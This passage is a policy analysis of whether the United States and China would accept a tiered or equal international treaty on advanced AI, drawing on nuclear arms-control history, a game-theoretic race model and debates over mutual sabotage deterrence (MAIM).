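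Trump took the same position at the UN General Assembly on 22 September, saying the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, told the Security Council that rapid progress was no reason to pause development or constrain it with new global structures. "A prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator," he said, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He expected Congress to regulate AI for Americans and advised other countries to legislate for their own people.

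Since both men meant AI in general, they were rejecting even limits much looser than a ban on superintelligence.

Trump was just as wary of working with China alone. On 26 September, two days after meeting Xi Jinping in Washington, he told reporters that he "would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot". He added, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." The runner who is far ahead in the footrace has much the same reason for not wanting to cancel it.

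Trump's tone softened in November. In a CBS interview he said that he didn't "mind guardrails", provided that they did not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. On 19 November he told the APEC summit in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements". Reports of his next remark differ. News' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) and VOA both quote him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", while Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* has "robust regulation". Opposing only "globalist" regulation would leave room for an agreement with China alone, while opposing "robust" regulation would rule out any strict limits.

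The next day, back at the White House, Trump announced such an agreement. He said AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us." KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said that the two presidents had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Neither government put this in a written statement, according to VOA.

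Joint guardrails would fit neither of the main designs, because they would restrict only the two leading states. But once those states had agreed on rules, they would be well placed to set rules for others.

The United States is maintaining tiers without a treaty. Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring data-centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to obtain US licences for advanced American chips. The aim is to stop Chinese companies from using the chips remotely. Trump has also said he will not allow American companies to build data centres abroad.

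These measures help explain why Washington has not proposed an AI version of the NPT. The model compares tiers only with a ban, but a leading state can also refuse to sign anything. Export controls let the United States restrict Brazil without promising it access to frontier models, sharing decisions with it or accepting an article on disarmament. A tiered treaty would be worth these concessions only if the United States could no longer hold other states back on its own, or if it needed their consent to inspections.

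### The claim about a two-year lead

In *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, an opinion piece in a Pakistani newspaper, Mahmood (2026) reports that "US policymakers" want to extend the American lead by up to two years before negotiating an AI agreement with China. He cites estimates that American laboratories are now six to twelve months ahead. Closing loopholes in the export controls would widen the gap, and China might then accept a deal quickly for fear of a worse one later.

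The piece names none of these policymakers, and neither Trump nor Kratsios set such a condition in the speeches and remarks described above. The claim is also hard to reconcile with events if it is meant to describe government policy. The United States agreed to a dialogue on AI in September and joint guardrails in November, although nobody claimed its lead had reached two years. But the dialogue involves no limits or verification, so Washington could still be waiting for a longer lead before it discusses a binding treaty.

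Negotiating from strength has supporters outside the government. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire combines targeted dialogue with "maximum pressure". He worked on AI policy towards China in the Biden administration, so his view is not evidence of Trump's. Salib wants the United States to be ready to use "the threat of throttling", but his aim is to encourage a mutual deal on the pace of AI development.

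A longer American lead would also make an equal ban less likely. It would give China more reason to sign, but it would raise America's chance of winning and so the value of continuing. By the time China was willing to accept an equal ban, the United States might no longer want one. Strategic arms treaties such as SALT II and New START set equal limits. In Mahmood's account of the Cold War, the superpowers reached such agreements at rough parity, or after the weaker side had concluded that it could not win. He finds no case in which a leading state gave up its overall advantage in a critical technology.

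### If the risk is 10 per cent

MIRI's researchers think leaders who prefer tiers have misjudged the danger. Scher and colleagues call a 10 per cent chance of extinction "unacceptable" and point out that governments impose strict safety rules on the nuclear industry for risks hundreds of times less likely. They support the figure with a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of researchers at top AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI outperformed humans at every task. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent.

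At a 10 per cent risk of extinction, the leader in the example loses 10 under tiers and gains 40 under a ban. To prefer tiers, it would have to value continuing at more than about 156, instead of 100. Even that is probably too generous to tiers, because the example makes the loss from extinction only ten times the gain from continuing, and it is hard to see why extinction should count for so little. If the loss (L) were 10,000, the value of continuing (V) would have to be above 1,150.

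The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two of MIRI's leaders, goes further. Its page *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* argues that no government would refuse a ban if it understood the threat, since its own people would die too. It concedes that a state might gamble if it believed that AI had a 95 per cent chance of bringing wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. In the invented example, a 5 per cent risk is just below the threshold, so the leader would take the gamble, for an expected gain of 45 instead of 40. But the book argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would almost certainly be fatal. V would then hardly matter, because no state would survive to benefit from it.

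Trump answers that the danger is very small. He told the UN that the people predicting death from AI had also predicted it from global warming. This argument is weak because a failed prediction about the climate would not show whether developers can control a superintelligent system. His remark in November that AI "may be too super" suggests that he sees some risk.

Other sceptics doubt that a ban would work. David Sacks, one of Trump's main AI advisers, contrasted China with the Cold War Soviet Union. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026). The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that arms control relies on counting and capping weapons, while AI is a general-purpose technology. It adds that China, which is behind, benefits if others slow down while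 it speeds up. The Washington Free Beacon compares a pause to unilateral disarmament by a country already under cyberattack.

This objection can succeed even if MIRI is right about the 10 per cent, because a ban that others secretly broke would not remove the whole risk. Let r be the risk that remains under the ban. The leader's expected gain from the ban is then (1 − r)B − rL, and it prefers tiers when

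p < (V − B + r(B + L)) / (V + L)

If the ban leaves a 5 per cent risk, the risk from continuing above which the leader would prefer the ban to tiers rises from 5.5 to about 10.2 per cent. At a 10 per cent risk from continuing, the leader would lose 12 under this ban and 10 under tiers, so it would very slightly prefer tiers.

Sacks gave no evidence that verification is impossible, and MIRI's draft contains detailed plans for finding chips and monitoring their use. If inspectors could reduce the remaining risk to 1 per cent, the line would fall to 6.4 per cent, and a leader who accepted MIRI's figure would again prefer the ban.

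## China's sovereign-equality stance

China would gain from a place in the upper tier of an AI treaty, for much the same reasons as the United States. Its diplomats nevertheless argue that every country has an equal right to develop AI. They base this on sovereign equality, the principle that states are equal in law whatever their size, wealth or power. Taken literally, their position rules out a tiered treaty, and the right to develop AI might rule out an equal ban as well.

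### Sovereign equality in the UN Charter and in Chinese diplomacy

The first principle in Article 2 of the UN Charter is "the sovereign equality of all its Members". The Charter does not define the phrase, but the General Assembly explained it in a 1970 declaration on friendly relations among states. Under the declaration, states have equal rights and duties and are equal members of the international community, whatever their economic, social or political differences. Each may choose its own political and economic system and must carry out its international obligations in good faith.

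Sovereign equality means equal legal status, which can coexist with large differences in power. The UN Charter affirms this principle but also gives China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States permanent Security Council seats and vetoes. Sovereign equality also permits unequal treaties, since a state exercises its sovereignty when it agrees to one. Brazil remained France's legal equal after joining the NPT, although it had accepted duties that France did not have.

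Chinese diplomats use "sovereign equality" to mean more than equal legal status. *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office, states that all countries are equally entitled to take part in global governance and to benefit from it. This extends equality to decisions and, to some extent, to their effects. The white paper rejects governance "dominated by a select few developed nations". That phrase alone would not cover dominance by China, which calls itself the largest developing country, but another passage opposes "dominance by a few countries" of any kind.

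The white paper explains the Global Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping proposed in September 2025 with sovereign equality as the first of its five concepts. The Chinese government says nearly 160 countries and international organisations support the initiative. Chatham House's *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026) describes the white paper as a balancing act between "global ambitions and financial restraint". Such restraint would matter for AI because giving poorer countries an equal share of its benefits would be expensive.

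China's idea of equality can include unequal duties that favour weaker states. On climate change, for example, China supports "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which richer countries must do more. A tiered AI treaty would instead favour stronger states, because those with the most powerful AI would have the lightest duties.

### Equal rights to develop AI

Xi announced the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) on 18 October 2023, a day after the United States tightened its controls on chip exports to China. The Initiative declares that all countries "should have equal rights to develop and use AI". It opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI" and creating barriers through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". It also calls for "equal rules for all countries" and supports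 discussions at the UN on an institution to govern AI. It recommends "tiered and category-based management", but this sorts AI systems, not states, by risk.

In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on AI capacity-building by consensus, with American support. The resolution encourages cooperation to help developing countries build and use AI, but is not binding. China has since held workshops to implement it, the third of which opened in Beijing in October 2025 (Xinhua, 2025). In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, a speech at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi (2026) promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, or about seven or eight a year for each member of the G77. He also promised cooperation centres with six regional groups and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. These measures would help Kenya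 use AI, but do little to help it train a frontier model.

The Global AI Governance Action Plan followed in July 2025 and included respect for sovereignty among its principles. The next year's conference produced two successors, one on cooperation and development and one on ethics, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026).

China also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 26 July 2025, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that promotes cooperation and governance and follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish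 the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Russia and Brazil among the founders. Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and several others signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026).

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* counts eight later members, which would bring the total to 37, about a fifth of the UN's membership. It also reports that WAICO had not yet settled its leadership and governance. WAICO's voting rule will therefore be an early test of whether China accepts an equal say for all members in an organisation it founded and hosts.

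António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO the "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative, according to a United Nations transcript. He also warned that "a handful of countries, or a handful of companies" could not govern AI, which rules out both an American monopoly and joint control by Washington and Beijing.

### The response to calls for a slowdown

Dario Amodei called for slower AI development on 12 September 2026 and also asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. Under these proposals, China would have had to slow down while the United States worked to stay ahead.

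Two days later Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should work together on AI. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). Guo's reply is good evidence that China would reject a slowdown designed to preserve an American lead, but little evidence of how it would respond to one on equal terms.

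Chinese officials had already made similar complaints. In August the foreign ministry objected to American pressure on countries to choose between the two powers' AI industries, according to Caixin Global's *Business Brief (Aug. 20)* (2026). On 9 September the commerce ministry accused the United States of seeking "technological hegemony and computing power monopoly", as Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported. Washington had accused Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The ministry called distillation a normal commercial practice.

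China did not sign the Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier AI later that month, although much of it resembles China's own proposals. Both the call and the 2023 Initiative favour human control and an international institution linked to the UN. China may have been less receptive to the call's demand for independent evaluators, since a foreign evaluator could learn a Chinese company's secrets. But the United States did not sign either, so China may simply not have wanted to accept limits before its rival did. The same week, China agreed to a dialogue on AI with Washington, and Xi proposed that the two countries "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

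Chinese leaders have also become more open about the dangers of AI. In his Shanghai speech Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, called this his first known mention of that risk specifically for AI. She doubted that he meant what Western safety researchers mean by it, because Chinese officials also use "control" for political control and cybersecurity. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) is more hopeful, and collects statements such as a call to ensure that humans can "press the stop button at critical moments". That call is compatible with a ban, but also with building superintelligence and relying on being able to shut it down.

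### How the stance fits each design

A tiered treaty that excluded China from the upper tier would contradict nearly everything in these texts. It would create an exclusive group that stopped other countries from developing AI, and it would probably rely on the chip controls that China condemns. Forethought's plan for a joint project has a similar problem because it leaves China out of the founding group.

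A treaty that put China in the upper tier would serve its interests but embarrass its diplomats. They have told Pakistan, Indonesia and Brazil that every country has an equal right to develop AI, and they would have to ask these founding members of WAICO to renounce frontier AI while China kept it. Xi said in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". An arrangement in which China and the United States both kept frontier AI would technically meet that standard, but it would not satisfy the states that had to give it up.

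China could try to avoid the contradiction by calling its privilege a responsibility. The white paper says "major countries" should show a sense of responsibility and lead by example, so a Chinese diplomat could describe the upper tier as guardians protecting everyone from dangerous AI. But the same paper says these countries should lead in honouring equality, and a country that forbade Brazil to do what it did itself would hardly be honouring equality.

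An equal ban raises a different difficulty, because "equal rights to develop and use AI" can be read in two ways. It could mean that no state may have a right that others lack. A ban on superintelligence would then be acceptable, because it would take the same right from all states, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did with nerve agents. It could also mean that every state has a right to develop AI that no treaty should take away, in which case a ban would violate that right for all of them.

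The Initiative's demand that AI "always remains under human control" supports the first interpretation, at least for superintelligence that nobody can control. China could accept a ban on only such systems without giving up anything it has claimed in the Initiative. It would find a cap on frontier AI harder to accept, because Chinese companies have already passed MIRI's limit and equal rules could preserve the American lead in computing power.

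MIRI's draft might also embarrass China by giving it too much power. China could use its seat on the Executive Council to block changes that harmed it, while Pakistan would have the same duties but no veto. An equal ban run by a larger council would better fit China's stated principle of sovereign equality. The draft's restrictions on outsiders would also be easier to defend if the UN authorised them, since China objects chiefly to unilateral coercion. If authorisation required a Security Council decision, China would have a veto there too.

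Requiring companies to be licensed would satisfy the demand for equal rules if Chinese, American and Kenyan companies had to meet the same standard. But China would probably see Trager and colleagues' certification scheme as an exclusive group if the founders were American allies. China might accept the same scheme if it helped write the rules.

### Principle or position

China's stance could plausibly reflect a principle it has held through decades of dealing with stronger powers. It could also reflect China's position in second place, since the runner-up benefits when the leader cannot keep others out. It is hard to tell which from current statements, because a country facing American chip controls would be expected to demand equal rights in either case.

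China's support for open-weight models could fit either explanation. Publishing weights lets other countries share the technology, as the 2023 Initiative recommends. But Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues in DigiChina that it also gives China a chance to make the world dependent on Chinese technology. She describes WAICO as both a bid to compete with the United States over AI governance and a way to bring developing countries into China's AI industry. Arcesati notes press reports that Beijing may restrict foreign access to some Chinese models. Restricting access to protect a lead would be strong evidence for the second explanation, though restricting models that could help terrorists would be weaker evidence.

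Another test is how China treats those it does not regard as equals. Johanna Costigan, also writing for DigiChina, points to Taiwan's effort to build a language model in traditional Chinese characters to reduce its dependence on Chinese data and models. She doubts that Beijing would support this effort, despite its calls for respect for other cultures. Beijing would answer that Taiwan is not a sovereign state, so the example is stronger evidence of a narrow principle than of hypocrisy.

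The nuclear record is a better test because China's position changed. China exploded its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964. On the same day it promised never to use nuclear weapons first and proposed a summit of all countries to discuss banning and destroying them. Beijing denounced the NPT in the late 1960s as a scheme to preserve the American and Soviet nuclear monopoly. It stayed out for more than two decades, although its 1964 test qualified it as one of the five privileged states. It joined as a nuclear-weapon state in 1992.

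China ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, the same month as the United States. It abstained in 2016 when the General Assembly voted to negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons, and it has not joined the resulting treaty, the TPNW.

| China's choice | If principle explains it | If position explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting the NPT in the 1960s | China refused a privilege that most states could not have | China wanted no limits while its arsenal was small, and the rival government in Taipei had signed in China's name |
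| Joining in 1992 | China hoped to press for disarmament from inside | China accepted a privileged status that cost it no weapons |
| Ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention | The ban was the same for every party | China gave up little, and Japan had to destroy chemical weapons it had abandoned in China |
| Staying out of the TPNW | China would disarm only if the other nuclear powers did too | China wanted to keep its arsenal |

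A commitment to sovereign equality explains China's rejection of the NPT fairly well, but the rejection can be explained without it. France also qualified as a nuclear-weapon state and also stayed out until 1992, without claiming to speak for the states that the treaty restricted. The principle explains less well why China joined in 1992 as a nuclear-weapon state, when the treaty still had the same two classes as in 1968. In the white paper that puts sovereign equality first, China also takes credit for a joint statement by "the five nuclear-weapon states", a group that exists only because the NPT treats states unequally.

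China's response to the two equal bans suggests that its support depends on what it would have to give up. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which required little of it, but not the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which would have required it to give up its nuclear arsenal. However, the chemical weapons treaty also bound the United States and Russia, while China would have had to disarm alone under the TPNW. Its choices therefore also fit a simpler rule, that it accepts an equal ban when its main rivals do.

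China's principles have still affected what it says and promises about its privilege as a nuclear-weapon state. In 1995 it denied that the NPT's extension let the five nuclear-weapon states keep their weapons forever. Before the 2026 review conference, Guo repeated that China would not use nuclear weapons first and kept its forces at the minimum level required, according to CGTN's *China's nuclear policy injects stability, certainty to the world, says FM spokesperson* (2026). But the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had about 600 warheads in January 2025 and that its arsenal was growing faster than any other state's.

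This record suggests that China's position predicts which treaties it joins better than its principles do, though it uses those principles to justify its choices. China could therefore accept an upper tier for AI after years of opposing exclusive groups. It would probably ask for terms that let it call the arrangement temporary and fair, such as a UN role and a promise that the privilege will end. Pakistan and Brazil would have good reason to ask for an end date. An equal ban would be easier for China to justify, but China would be unlikely to accept one unless the United States accepted the same limits at the same time and the ban did not leave China permanently behind.

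## Rivalry among the privileged states of a tiered treaty

If China accepted a place in the upper tier, it would share it with its main rival. A tiered treaty keeps other states out of the competition for the most powerful AI, but it may do nothing to slow the competition between the states it favours. Nuclear specialists distinguish horizontal proliferation, the spread of weapons to new states, from vertical proliferation, a build-up by states that already have them. The NPT has done much more to limit horizontal proliferation than vertical proliferation.

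### The nuclear build-up under the NPT

Malaysia told the 1995 conference that the United States and the Soviet Union had 38,700 warheads in 1970, the year the NPT entered into force. The world total then rose by about 80 per cent, to a peak of about 70,000 in 1986. The states that had promised not to acquire the bomb mostly kept their word during this buildup, though India, South Africa and Pakistan, all outside the treaty, built one or came close to doing so.

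Nearly all of the increase in warheads was Soviet. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967 and had fallen to about 23,000 by 1986, while the Soviet one more than tripled. The NPT protected the Soviet Union's place among the five nuclear-weapon states and left it free to catch up with the United States. China could use an AI treaty similarly, because its companies are behind American ones and the treaty would hold back all their other competitors.

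The two superpowers limited their arsenals through separate treaties. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) led to a 1972 agreement that froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. It did not limit warheads, so both sides fitted several to each missile. In 1987 they agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the START treaty of 1991 cut their long-range forces. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 missiles and bombers to deliver them, with on-site inspections, as VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* explains.

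The 1972 agreement limited launchers because satellites could count them, but it did not limit how many warheads each missile carried. A FLOP threshold has a similar weakness, because better training methods produce more capable models with the same number of operations. The agreement came four years after states began signing the NPT. If AI training methods became three times as efficient every year, a similar delay would let a privileged state match a training run that had previously taken 81 times as many operations.

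### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, and no new limits have replaced it. Two days later, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the United States and Russia talked. Even if both kept to it, that deal would have run out in August. VietNamNet reports that Russia says it offered to keep the warhead limits for another year and received no answer. A few Cold War agreements survive, including one from 1971 on reducing the risk of nuclear war, but Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* (2026) notes that they do not limit arsenals.

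The United States wants China to join any new nuclear arms treaty. China has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Beijing has long said that the other two should make large cuts first. Russia in turn wants any talks to take account of British and French weapons, and France announced in March that it would enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing its size. Two privileged states would be easier to bring together than five, but even two could have the same dispute. An equal limit on AI training would suit the United States if it was ahead, and China could demand that the leader cut back first.

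Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Kang reported in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* that their statement promised dialogues on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and reducing nuclear risks, but set no limits on their own arsenals. Xi called for banning and destroying all nuclear weapons. Trump was less hopeful, saying, "Once you have the nuclear weapons, it's very hard not to have them." Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told the Associated Press that the meeting could at best start a process leading to sustained talks.

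### A race with fewer teams

An AI treaty could have the same gap, with firm rules against new competitors and none for the existing ones. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a mathematical model that helps show how dangerous a race among the existing competitors might be. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can move faster by taking fewer safety precautions.

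Each team has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and µ. It chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The project succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s. Differences in capability mostly decide the race when µ is high, but a team gains a lot by lowering its safety level when µ is low.

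A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety.

Suppose first that the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. All n teams choose the same safety level, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/µ. But its project is now riskier if it wins, which costs it ε/n. At the equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal, which gives

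s = µ / (en)

and therefore a risk of disaster of

1 − µ / (en)

If µ is at least as large as en, the teams take every precaution and the risk is zero. With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the risk is 50 per cent. With five teams, each chooses one fifth, and the risk is 80 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Setting µ = 1 gives the following risks.

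| Enmity | What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | Its own capability | 67% | 83% |
| 1 | Every team's capability | 67% | 83% |
| 0.5 | Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| 0.5 | Its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| 0.5 | Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Going from five teams to two lowers the risk in every row, which supports a tiered treaty. The effect can reverse when skill matters far more than cutting corners and teams know only their own capability, because a larger field then makes a weak team taking big risks less likely to win. But two teams that are complete enemies and know each other's capability face about the same risk as five that are half as hostile. A treaty that removed three competitors could therefore lose the whole benefit by making the remaining two more hostile, for example if each became convinced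 that the other was now the only obstacle to dominating the world.

There could also be more teams, in the model's sense, than privileged states. If a treaty reserved frontier AI for the United States and China, several American companies could still race both one another and their Chinese competitors. To reduce the race to two teams, each government would have to merge its companies' projects or stop them from competing on speed.

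More surprisingly, the teams are safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. At e = 1, a leader takes a 20 per cent risk if it is 0.8 ahead and a 90 per cent risk if it is 0.1 ahead.

A later study, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, finds that revealing rivals' capabilities can reduce or increase the danger. Teams compete less when they learn they are far apart, but may neglect safety to win when they learn they are close. If Chinese models are only months behind American ones, the United States and China are probably close enough for this to be a risk. Inspections that revealed how close they were could therefore make the race more dangerous unless the treaty also limited what they built.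 Such a limit would require inspections, since neither state could otherwise trust the other to comply.

Nobody can measure µ or e for real governments, so these percentages are not forecasts. An enmity of 1 is also extreme, since it means a government would consider a rival's success as bad as a catastrophe. Leaders who believed superintelligence might kill everyone should have an e well below 1, and the model would then predict more caution. The model also leaves out binding agreements, which Armstrong and colleagues suggest friendlier teams could use to escape the equilibrium.

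### Deterrence by sabotage

Fear of sabotage might restrain the privileged states even if no treaty did. Hendrycks and colleagues, whose nonproliferation plan is aimed at rogue actors, think major powers may soon deter one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a devastating one in return. Under MAIM, a state that tried to dominate the world through AI would expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeded, by cyberattack or, in the extreme case, by physically attacking data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing this dynamic, not advocating attacks.

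*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a state that alone controlled superintelligence might overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents, and that Russia, for example, would not trust an American promise to use it peacefully. Rivals would therefore have a strong motive to interfere, and could do so because the largest data centres are hard to hide or put underground. The main red line would be an "intelligence recursion", in which a large number of AI systems develop their successors without human researchers.

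To keep such a system stable, states would have to explain what they would not tolerate, respond in gradual steps, build data centres away from cities and eventually accept some inspection. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that mutual threats of sabotage may arise by default, but that they would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could disrupt it.

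One criticism is that sabotage would not be much of a punishment. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, pointed out that a state loses its AI programme whether it stops voluntarily or its rivals destroy it. Let G be what the state gains if its project succeeds, compared with stopping, D the extra harm it suffers if it carries on and its rivals disable the project, and q the chance that they manage to. The threat deters the state only if

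q > G / (G + D)

If losing the programme is the only penalty, the extra harm, D, is zero, and even a 99 per cent chance of sabotage will not deter a state. If D is as large as the possible gain, the chance of sabotage must be above 50 per cent to deter it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that D would not be zero, because a state determined to continue would have to spend heavily to protect its project and would face increasingly severe responses. They add that MAIM could still help against such a state by slowing it down and steering it away from the riskiest methods.

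But severe responses are harder to threaten convincingly. The US government declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China's leaders might therefore rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Both writers also doubt that sabotage would achieve much, because a state can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere. Michael Mazarr of RAND says in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat is not credible.

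It is also hard to know when to act. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI may improve gradually, with no single step that obviously justifies sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague threat can still deter, and note that no country has taken down the American power grid even though nobody has defined which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response. The comparison is rather weak, because a country would gain little from blacking out America in peacetime but might expect to gain enormously from superintelligence.

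States could also misread what they saw. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of China buying chips for a national cloud service while American officials conclude that it is about to build superintelligence. States that watched only chips and data centres could also miss a breakthrough. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had needed far less infrastructure than its American rivals. Given this uncertainty, each side might strike first because it expected the other to do so.

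Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information is dangerous, but think this is true of any race to superintelligence. They also write that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to find out and respond. David Abecassis, one of the researchers behind MIRI's draft agreement, thinks it might take only days or weeks. If it did, the red line would come too late. An earlier line, such as a limit on the size of training runs, would leave more time but also restrict more of the ordinary work on AI.

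Deterrence would probably not last. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that better hardware and methods would make it temporary, and that it can work only if the main decision-makers already believe in it. Hendrycks and Khoja largely agree that it would be temporary, but hope MAIM would hold for some years, until states could replace it with something easier to verify.

In a tiered treaty, the threat of sabotage, as in mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), could help enforce a ceiling on American and Chinese projects when no court or inspectorate could force either government to comply. To prevent spread, the treaty would also require both states to protect their model weights from theft, yet MAIM would require them to leave their projects open to disruption by a rival. They might manage both by guarding the weights closely and keeping their data centres above ground. Brazil and Kenya,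 however, could neither carry out such threats nor protect themselves if a false alarm led to a war between the two powers.

Some of MAIM's critics would prepare for the race instead of trying to slow it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the United States more resilient and better able to counter an adversary's AI. This might reduce the damage from a race, but it would not limit what either state built.

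### What the United States and China have agreed

After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced that the United States and China would hold a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI, to meet by November, and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what the two sides would tell each other. A working channel could prevent some false alarms, such as by letting China explain a large purchase of chips before American officials assumed the worst. But neither state accepted any limit on its own AI development.

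The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions goes further, but it applies only to how armed forces use AI. Bessent said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He also said this had nothing to do with competition over AI, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Both states could follow the rule and still keep training larger models.

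Xi had reached a narrower agreement with President Biden in November 2024, when both affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the agreement appeared in a White House statement and that an official Chinese summary echoed it. The unwritten Shenzhen understanding covers far more military decisions. The American account of it comes from Bessent's interview, while the Chinese state news agency reported a more general remark, that the two countries should work together to keep AI "under human control" (Rediff, 2026).

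TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments also have not explained how they would monitor compliance, or decided which operations count as major and how much a human must do. An officer who approved every recommendation within seconds might satisfy the rule without exercising much judgment. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machines unless the two sides defined which decisions humans had to make. The Chinese armed forces want to use AI to decide faster than their opponents. In September, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

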